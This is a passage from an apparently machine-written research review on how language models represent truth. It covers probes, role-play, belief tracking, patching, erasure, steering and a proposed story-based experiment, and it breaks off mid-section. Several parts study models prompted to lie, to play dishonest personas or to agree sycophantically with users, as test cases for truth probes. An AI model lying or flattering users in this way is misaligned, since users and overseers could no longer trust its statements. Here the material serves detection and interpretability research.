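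### Explicit fiction and invented facts

Stories had much less effect than role-play. The user asked for a science-fiction story, the model's scripted reply supplied one, and questions on its topic followed. The margin barely moved after a story about a civilization inside the Sun. It moved somewhat more, but still much less than in role-play, after a story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious. The researchers suggest that stories have less effect because they are openly pretense. They tracked only the factuality direction, so the model could also have encoded elsewhere what was true in the story.

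Familiarity may matter too. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with invented statements that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Across 21 models, it measures how many true statements stop counting as true when either the well-known fiction or the invented statements are counted as true.

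One of their two methods was to retrain a probe with the fictional or invented statements relabeled as true. This moved under 2% of true statements across the boundary for cities, under 4% for medicines and under 8% for word definitions. The test gave the models no new text, so their activations stayed the same. The results show that the boundary around true statements is fairly robust to relabeling, but they don't show what happens to a model's truth values when it reads fiction.

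The other way was to put 100 such statements in the prompt and ask whether a true statement was true, false or neither. This had a much larger effect:

| Topic | True statements lost after invented statements (median) | After familiar fiction (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51–53% | 17–27% |
| Word definitions | 49–67% | 29–34% |

The ranges cover two varieties of each kind of statement. Familiar fiction disturbed the answers less, which fits the weak effect of stories on Gemma. But "neither" counted as a loss, even though it is a natural answer after 100 sentences about places that don't exist. The researchers did not probe the activations under these prompts, so the losses may have occurred only in the answers.

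Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put the supposition into the sentence itself. They probed sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a statement that the probe classifies as true and x is any other statement that it does not classify as false. The stability of P is

stability = number of x for which "Given x, P" stays above the threshold for "true" / number of x tested

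If a statement passes for 9 out of 10 suppositions, its stability is 0.9. The median stability across models was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. Among statements to which the probe gave similar probabilities on their own, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenges from a user in 83.3% of model-topic combinations.

So a value read under a supposition predicts something about behavior that the plain value doesn't. But it may not measure conditional belief. The training labels treat "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false, and otherwise give it the same label as P, whether or not x is relevant to P. The link to behavior is also only a correlation.

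### A character's belief next to the facts

All these experiments follow a single value as the prompt changes, while research on false beliefs looks for two values at once. In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and tried to decode whether the statement was true for an all-seeing observer and whether it was true for Noor.

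| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True for the observer | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

Probes trained on the attention heads of Mistral-7B could decode the observer's value from many heads. For the character's value, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Probes on some heads could also identify all four combinations of the two values.

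The table shows why the character's value is hard to decode by accident. A weighted sum of "the statement mentions almond milk" and "Noor sees the swap" cannot reproduce the last column, because seeing the swap makes one statement true for her and the other false. If those were the only clues, the model would have to combine them before a linear probe could succeed. This is fairly good evidence that a model can encode two context-relative truth values for one sentence in the same run. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt stated Alice's opinion directly. Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's value as the model's own belief, but both values concern the story rather than the actual world, since the pitcher is fictional.

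They then tested whether these values affect the model's answers. Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and only 33% when it was false. Steering toward "true for the character" had almost no effect (30% on false beliefs). Steering along a closely related direction, "true for the character and false for the observer", raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered it on true beliefs to 85%. Random directions had little effect. The character's value could therefore be decoded along a direction that barely affected the answers. The direction that worked might encode something simpler, that the character is mistaken.

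Later studies traced the computation in more detail, and they suggest that a model can track beliefs without assigning truth values to sentences at all. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which, say, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. According to their analysis of Llama-3-70B, the model answers a question about Carla's belief as follows:

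1. It tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the token for each drink, it stores the tags of the matching character and container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it uses their tags to retrieve the tag of the matching drink, here "second".
4. It uses that tag to look up the word "coffee".

To test the last step, they copied the activation at the final token from a run on another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. Copying it at layers 34–52 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Copying it past layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". So the middle layers held the position of the answer, and the word itself appeared in later layers. The model used these values to answer, but none of them needs to represent what is true according to Carla.

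Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found something closer to a truth value. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model must say where Alice would go to find it. The researchers paired such stories with photographs taken before or after the move, and with Python programs in which one variable either keeps a copy of an old list or follows later changes to it. In every case, the model has to decide whether a representation is out of date.

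The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time between matched prompts. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the heads that responded to whether the representation was out of date were mainly in layers 29–35. The heads that retrieved the answer were in layers 36–46, and the two sets had little overlap.

They then steered 22 of the earlier heads. On questions about beliefs, a direction from the photograph prompts shifted the model's preference toward the other location by 23.2 points on its token-score scale. A direction from the belief prompts shifted it by 20.9, and one from code by 15.6. Reversing the directions reversed the effect. Directions transferred less well to the other tasks, producing 23–68% of the effect of each task's own direction.

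The signal that the belief no longer matches the world therefore helps determine the answer, although the answer is only "Elm Avenue". It counts as an intermediate value here, one that concerns whether a representation is true. But Sahin and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the signal is the direction that separates true statements from false ones. With only two locations to choose from, it is also hard to distinguish from a general push toward the older location.

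### Playing a role or changing beliefs?

Lampinen and colleagues favor the view that the model was playing a role over the view that its beliefs had changed. When they scripted an argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the decoded values flipped back and forth with each speaker. This fits role-playing better, since people seldom change their beliefs with every turn of an argument. When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the result was much the same as with a script. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the values much of the way back.

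*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) directly compares role-play with deeper changes and supports the same conclusion. The researchers had models play 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented the false claims as the model's own statements, challenged the model, and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claims.

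For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly across many subjects. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift of the false claims toward "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training, which also instills the persona's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
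| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The shift of 0.28 is for claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators.) Prompting alone also changed the probe's output very little, although the model identified itself as the persona every time. So a model can thoroughly adopt a persona while its decoded truth values stay close to the facts.

Under every method, role-play still shifted the probe's scores in favor of false statements the persona would have believed, relative to those it would have rejected. This held for all 15 historical personas with prompting and with fine-tuning on replies in character. The activations may therefore carry some information about what is true for the persona, even when it is too weak to make a false claim look true. After the fine-tuning, false claims that the persona believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements from the same era.

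These small shifts are hard to reconcile with the complete reversals in Gemma. Where the activations were read probably doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a user's statement, and Lampinen and colleagues at the model's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn. A better explanation may be that a prompt to play Darwin openly asks the model to pretend, as a request for a story does, while the chakra conversation draws the model into a role step by step. The studies also used different models and topics, so this remains a guess.

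The evidence favors role-play over a lasting change of belief, but "role-play" covers two possibilities. The model might keep encoding whether claims are true in the actual world while it speaks in character, in a form that the factuality direction does not capture. Or it might stop computing that value for the topic under discussion and compute it again once the role ends. The quick reversals fit both, because a conversation does not change what the model learned in training. The model would have an unexpressed truth value during the role-play only in the first case.

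A probe trained on many role-play conversations, with answers labeled by the facts, could help decide between them if it also worked on new topics. Jayabahu's probes did something similar, but only when the prompt stated the fact. When the models had to infer the fact, none in that study lied reliably enough for a proper test.

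## How can one test whether a value drives the output?

Even if a probe recovered the facts from every role-play conversation, the model might not have used them while speaking in character. To find out, researchers have to change the truth value inside the model and see what else changes. They can erase it, replace it with a value from another run, or push the activation along a chosen direction. They have to check the probe itself before doing any of this.

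### Control tasks

A probe with enough parameters can learn an arbitrary rule. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on meaningless labels. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define

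selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network did almost as well on nonsense, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes than the other probe's similar accuracy.

A control with random labels has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position.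 All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC. When probing for truth in a story, researchers could shuffle the labels among sentences that mention the same city.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. That claim is too strong when the property is truth, because a probe for common belief would also be highly selective. Control tasks can rule out memorization by the probe, but they can't rule out that it detects a correlated property, and they don't test whether the model uses what the probe detects.

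### Erasing a value

If a model needs a property, removing it should hurt the model's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every activation.
3. Repeat with a new probe until none does better than guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and compare its output with the original.

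They applied it to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it was predicting in this test, and it predicted about 94% of them correctly before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After removing random directions |
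|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT uses this information, since removing random dimensions did far less harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing almost any 738 of them would ruin its predictions.

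BERT may make slight use of information about where phrases start, even though this information is decodable and erasing it did no harm when the model could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random directions. They also suggest that earlier layers may process phrase boundaries, in which case the model would have used this information before the last layer.

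### Copying a value from another run

Patching replaces part of a model's computation in one run with the corresponding part from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save an activation from that run and insert it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation carries information that the model uses to locate landmarks.

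Researchers can also copy only the position along one direction v, which must have length 1:

patched activation = activation in B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here p_A and p_B are the positions along v in the two runs. Steering instead adds a fixed multiple of the direction, αv, and doesn't need a second run. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes adding −2 times a truth direction at layer 15 of a Llama model. Steering is easy to apply, but a large α can produce activations that no text would produce. A related method removes the direction. By the reasoning in *From Directions to Cones* (2025), removing a direction that encodes truth should change the answer about a true statement from "Yes" to "No".

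*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* also used patching to reveal the mismatches between decodability and use. The researchers trained a 12-layer vision model to count black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. The model has a token for each square of the image and a summary token from which it reads the count. The researchers copied tokens between an image with two objects and a version with one removed.

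| Layers | Tokens for objects | Summary token |
|---|---|---|
| Early | count hardly decodable; copying changes the answer | count hardly decodable; copying has no effect |
| Middle | count poorly decodable; copying changes the answer | above 90% decodable; copying has no effect |
| Final | above 90% decodable; copying has no effect | highly decodable; copying changes the answer |

In the middle layers, the answer changed even when the copied token belonged to the object present in both images, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. This information was incomplete, since copying three of the tokens in a test with four objects never restored the count of four. A probe that has to name the exact count from one token would therefore do badly.

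The count can be decoded from both the object tokens and the middle layers of the summary token, but changing it in either place does not affect the output, for different reasons. After the last attention block, no information can move from an object token to the summary token, so the count in the object token cannot affect the output. For the summary token, the researchers tentatively suggest that layers after the middle ones are still writing the count into it. If so, replacing the count in the middle layers fails because later layers write the original count again.

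A language model's last layer produces the next word from the final token alone. A truth value that can be decoded only at earlier tokens of that layer therefore can't affect the next word.

### Did the intervention change the right thing?

An intervention can leave part of its target in place or change other information too. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems with validation probes, which they train on separate data where the properties vary independently. For an intervention that replaces one value with another, the scores are:

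completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's probabilities and the intended ones

selectivity = 1 − (change in another property's probabilities / largest possible change)

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

(This selectivity describes an intervention and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

Suppose researchers try to change "true in the novel" to "false in the novel", and a validation probe then gives "false" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probability of "true in the actual world" also falls from 0.8 to 0.6, when it could have changed by at most 0.8. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability is 0.82.

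Canby and colleagues tested interventions on whether BERT encodes the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. These are the scores in the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erasure, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

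Erasure did much worse than linear replacement even though both used the same classifiers. The researchers argue that erasure produces activations unlike any the model normally handles, because "boys" can replace "boy" but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The same should apply to truth, since changing a story can make a sentence false in it, but few ordinary changes would leave the sentence with no truth value. So replacement is the better choice for truth values, although no method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than BERT.

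A positive result is hard to interpret when an intervention has low selectivity, meaning that it also affects things other than its target. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful intervention may remove its target more completely but also do more unintended damage, and that damage alone can change the answer. Comparison runs help with this problem. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit's effect to differ from the effects of no edit, a random edit and an edit toward the wrong target.

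### The right answer through the wrong pathway

A precise intervention can still change the answer by a route that the model never normally takes. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input to its output through three internal numbers:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output (2h₂ + h₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

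The network uses only h₃, since it ignores h₁ and h₂ is always 0 in normal use. Yet patching along the sum of h₁ and h₂ produces exactly the output we would expect if that direction carried the input. This happens because the difference in h₁ between the two runs sets h₂ to 2.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". A computer search found a direction inside one feed-forward block that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the preference for the right name by 47%, although copying the block's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that the next step ignores, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream at the same layer passed this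 test, with a reduction of 141% before and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model favors the wrong name on average.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think the size of the shift matters more, because several components can contribute to one answer.

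Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject h₃ itself. They calculate that patching from input 5 into input 1 along the part of h₃ that affects the output gives only 1.8. But the patching formula requires rescaling this part to length 1, which they don't do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction affects a network's output when that output is a single number. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

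Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could tell when an intervention had activated one. They used a computer search to find the direction that best changed the answer on a task that required choosing "he" or "she". When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the pathways.

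In unmodified models, a check for reliance on abnormal activity flagged at most 0.8% of the successes from standard patching and steering. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of cases in which an added pathway kept each neuron within its normal range. The safest intervention is to copy a whole activation from one real run to another. Results from a direction optimized to change the answer need the most additional evidence.

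### When the model compensates

Interventions can also miss a value that the model uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer made another increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after disabling single attention heads in several model families. This compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied considerably between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. So if changing a truth value has no effect on the answer, later layers may have compensated for the change.

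Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers silenced a motor-planning region in mice. The region's activity quickly recovered when they silenced it in one hemisphere, but did not recover during the planning period when they silenced it in both. If a model seems to hold a truth value in two places, researchers should likewise change both in the same run.

Researchers should also vary the prompts, because an intervention that does nothing in one set of contexts can affect behavior in another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows this with a small constructed network.

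Hu and colleagues add that one cannot tell what a component does just from its effect on the answer. They recommend first stating the component's supposed role, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

### A proposed test with stories

Testing these predictions for truth in a story requires prompts in which truth in the story, truth in the actual world and the requested answer vary independently. No published study appears to have used such prompts and then intervened on all three, so the following is a proposal.

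The closest precedent is the work of Minder and colleagues, who patched activations between paired prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in the instruction, only in the answer given in the prompt, or only in the answer from stored knowledge. However, their targets were city names and the choice between two sources, not truth values.

Suppose that in one novel the French government moves from Paris to London and stays there, while in another it moves to London and later returns.

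| Novel | Sentence | True in the novel | True in the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government stays in London | "London is the capital of France" | yes | no |
| Government stays in London | "Paris is the capital of France" | no | yes |
| Government returns to Paris | "London is the capital of France" | no | no |
| Government returns to Paris | "Paris is the capital of France" | yes | yes |

Both novels mention both cities, so a probe can't identify what is true in a novel just by matching words. The experiment would need novels about many countries, including one in which the English government moves to Paris. Otherwise a probe could identify what is true in the actual world from the word "Paris" alone.

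After the sentence, the prompt asks either whether it is true in the novel or whether it is true in the actual world. It also tells the model to reply "A" for true and "B" for false, or the reverse. This gives 16 prompts for each country. Across them, knowing one of truth in the novel, truth in the world and the requested letter doesn't help predict either of the others.

The researchers would then proceed as follows:

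1. Keep the examples for which the model answers both questions correctly with either lettering.
2. Train a probe for each value on some countries and test it on others. Read the two truth values at the end of the sentence and again just before the reply, and the requested letter only just before the reply.
3. Change each value in turn by copying its position along the relevant direction from a matching prompt. For truth in the novel, that prompt has the same sentence but the other ending.
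4. Use validation probes to check that the target changed and the other two values did not. Repeat with random directions and changes of the same size.
5. Record the model's reply and its answer to a later question that depends on the value without asking for it.

For the last step, the prompt could say that the narrator wins a horse if the sentence is true in the novel and a boat otherwise, then ask what the narrator wins. A second question could ask whether a character who travels from Dover to the French parliament must cross the sea. If changing the value changes the answer about the prize but not the one about the journey, the value probably concerns the sentence's truth rather than the novel's geography. Minder and colleagues found that their models did better when they could copy an answer from the prompt, so such questions may require a fairly capable model.

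Since the question comes after the sentence, the activations at the end of the sentence are the same whichever question follows. Researchers can therefore make one change to those activations and compare its effects on all the questions. They should also run a version with the question first, because a model that has already processed a question about the actual world may never compute what is true in the novel.

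The possible results of reversing "true in the novel" are:

| Result | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| The reply about the novel changes, but the reply about the actual world does not | The value drives the reply about the novel |
| The prize changes | The value is intermediate for that question, because the answer depends on it without expressing it |
| The reply about the actual world changes, but random changes have no such effect | The value drives a reply that should not depend on it |
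| Only later activations change | The model uses the value, but its role is unclear |
| Nothing changes, in several layers and contexts, even when researchers change every known copy | The value is probably idle |
| Random changes have the same effect | The intervention may only have damaged the model |
| The validation probe still finds the old value | The intervention failed |

The most informative case for this report is a prompt about the actual world where truth in the novel can still be decoded just before the reply. If reversing that truth value at that point leaves the reply unchanged but changes the prize in a later question, the value affects the later answer without driving the first.

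### A variant with "will"

The novel experiment tests truth relative to a story. To get closer to Lewis's semantic values, researchers could use "It is raining" and "It is raining now", which assert the same thing alone but behave differently under "will". The prompt would describe the weather on an island in the morning and in the afternoon, with the two varying independently, and place the speaker in the morning. The researchers would then reverse the encoded value for one time of day. If the model evaluates sentences as tense logic does, its judgments should change like this:

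| Sentence to judge | Reverse the morning value | Reverse the afternoon value |
|---|---|---|
| "It is raining" | changes | stays the same |
| "It is raining now" | changes | stays the same |
| "It will be the case that it is raining" | stays the same | changes |
| "It will be the case that it is raining now" | changes | stays the same |

The afternoon value is the interesting one because it does not affect what the speaker asserts with either short sentence. If the predicted pattern appeared, the model would be using that value to judge a longer sentence.

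However, the pattern would also appear if the model stored the fact that it rains in the afternoon and never evaluated "It is raining" at that time. To separate the two explanations, researchers could find the direction using sentences about shops being open or lamps being lit, then apply it to the rain sentences. It should still work if it encodes "true in the afternoon", but not if it encodes only facts about shops and lamps.

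## Do truth directions control true/false answers?

In simpler interventions on plain factual statements, researchers push a statement's activation toward "true" or "false" and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Most of these statements have no story or premise before them, so the results are only indirect evidence about truth in a story or Lewis's semantic values.

### Turning "false" into "true"

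Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect the model's true/false answer. They gave Llama-2-13B two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. This shifted the answer toward "TRUE" at three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement (its last word and the period), and the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For their main experiment, they chose the end of the statement, which comes before the model is prompted for a verdict.

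At that point they added a truth direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. For false statements, they measured

effect = (D after − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

Here D is the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, an intervention that raises D for false statements to 0.25 has an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

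All the tests used statements about Spanish words, while the directions came from other kinds of text:

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
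| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Intervening with a direction derived from sentences about cities almost completely reversed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. This is good evidence that something along that direction drives the answer, but the last row makes it harder to say what. The direction in that row came from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It was a poor classifier of truth but still changed the verdicts a lot, so an intervention can evidently change a true/false answer by changing something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text (correlation 0.95), but they list the result among those they could not explain.

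Later studies found similar effects. When the prompt included a relevant text, Adarsh and colleagues flipped every test answer in three of their four models, and between 11% and 100% in the fourth, depending on the dataset. These figures are for the layer and strength that flipped the most answers. The researchers had told the model in their prompts which choice to give, so the vectors may encode the planned answer.

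In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a direction for correct answers and shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. They also erased the information about correctness and found that probe accuracy fell to chance. They take this to show that the direction is necessary, but it shows only that the probes need the information. Testing whether the model needs it would require checking how the erasure affects the model's answers.

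### Good probes can steer badly

In the smaller Llama model, directions from logistic regression had much less effect than the difference of means, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this by testing a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ

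Here θ is the difference of means, Σ records how activations vary among statements with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that the researchers choose. In the earlier example, where truth affects only the first of two numbers, the formula gives these directions, ignoring their length:

| λ | Direction |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | (1, −1) |
| 2/3 (the average variance of the two numbers) | (2, −1) |
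| very large | (1, 0) |

So λ sets where a direction lies between (1, −1), the best sorting rule, and (1, 0), which changes only the number that truth affects.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions fairly, they scaled each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Probes worked best when λ was close to the average variance, reaching an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's direction moved the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one 21–64% as far as pushing along the difference of means did. The difference of means was a worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60–0.89. The gap between the best probe and the best push appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, covering both truthfulness and sentiment.

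A failed intervention along a probe's direction is weak evidence that a model's output doesn't depend on a truth value it encodes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports on 25 prompts where Minerva-7B gave a false word instead of the true one. Erasing the direction that a linear probe used changed the output in only 3 cases, no more than erasing the direction for an unrelated word, and never restored the true word. Erasing the direction for the false word restored the true one in 11 cases. The probe's direction did not control the wording, but the model could still have used the same information along a direction closer to the difference of means.

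The choice of layer can cause the same kind of failure. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks.

### General and specific truth directions

A model may also have many truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that some of them work for almost any subject, others for a single kind of statement, and many for something in between. The researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds:

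- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (descriptions of actions, each followed by a verdict on whether the action is wrong)

They added two sets of lies. In one, the model drops its own answer to a science question and agrees with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as the lie.

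On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement did well on the other four but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on both sets of lies. In the dishonest-person prompts, a probe for plain truth should score near 0 and a probe for the answer the prompt calls for should score near 1. We would expect a score near 0.5 from a probe that gives the two properties about equal weight. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together classified all of them well.

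To isolate general and specific directions, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe and erased its direction, as in amnesic probing. They did this in three steps, training the probes on:

1. all the datasets together, which gives a series of general directions
2. groups of datasets that share directions among themselves
3. each dataset separately, using what remains of the activations

The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The directions from the last step did well on their own dataset but performed close to chance on most others.

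The fictional statements are the most relevant to context-relative truth, because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a story. Probes for empirical truth counted such statements as true. But when the researchers erased all the information that a linear probe could use for one kind of statement, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly. Fictional truth therefore seems to share some directions with other kinds of truth and to have some of its own. The researchers did not test whether the fictional directions affect answers about fiction.

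### Steering toward truth made answers worse

For their steering experiment, they switched to Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, for instance another person's name, and measured

preference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

At layer 15 they added −2 times a truth direction. The minus sign presumably means that their directions point from honest to dishonest. Directions specific to one dataset raised the preference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the model initially gives the correct answer 80% of the combined probability, these changes bring that share to about 81% and 79%, respectively.

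The effects were larger when the model already strongly favored the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and close to zero when it favored the wrong one. So the specific directions mostly reinforced answers that the model already had right. The useful specific directions made the wrong answer less likely without changing the likelihood of the correct one. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

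The paper's explanation is that a general probe adds up many specific directions, and only the specific ones affect the output. The sum can still be useful for monitoring. It also includes variation related to agreeing with users, which has little to do with recalling facts. The direction specific to sycophantic lies did even more harm than the general one.

Another result from the same study shows how a sum like this could classify well and steer badly. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes was a mediocre predictor of whether one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version that gives more weight to numbers that vary more was almost perfect (R² = 0.98):

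similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

In this formula, Σ describes how the test activations vary. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The probes' ordinary similarity is −0.92, but their weighted similarity is 0.995 because nearly all the variation in their scores comes from the first coordinate. The probes would classify statements almost identically, but adding their weights to an activation would push it in nearly opposite directions. The researchers took their directions from probes, so the general direction may have harmed answers through components that barely affect classification.

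The test also doesn't directly measure judgments of truth, because a model choosing between two names has not yet written a statement that could be true or false. A direction might control the model's verdict on a finished sentence, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, without helping the model recall a fact. The negative result therefore doesn't show that the general direction has no effect on outputs, and it did change the output in this test, though the wrong way.

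### Which parts of a truth probe matter?

*Decodability is Not Causality* returns to true/false verdicts and breaks a truth probe into its components. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements incorrectly. At the last token of the prompt, in layer 20, they took the general truth direction defined by Bürger and colleagues as their probe w. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features rewrites the activation there as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the strength fᵢ with which that feature is active. The probe's score is then approximately

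w · activation ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

They ranked the features in two ways:

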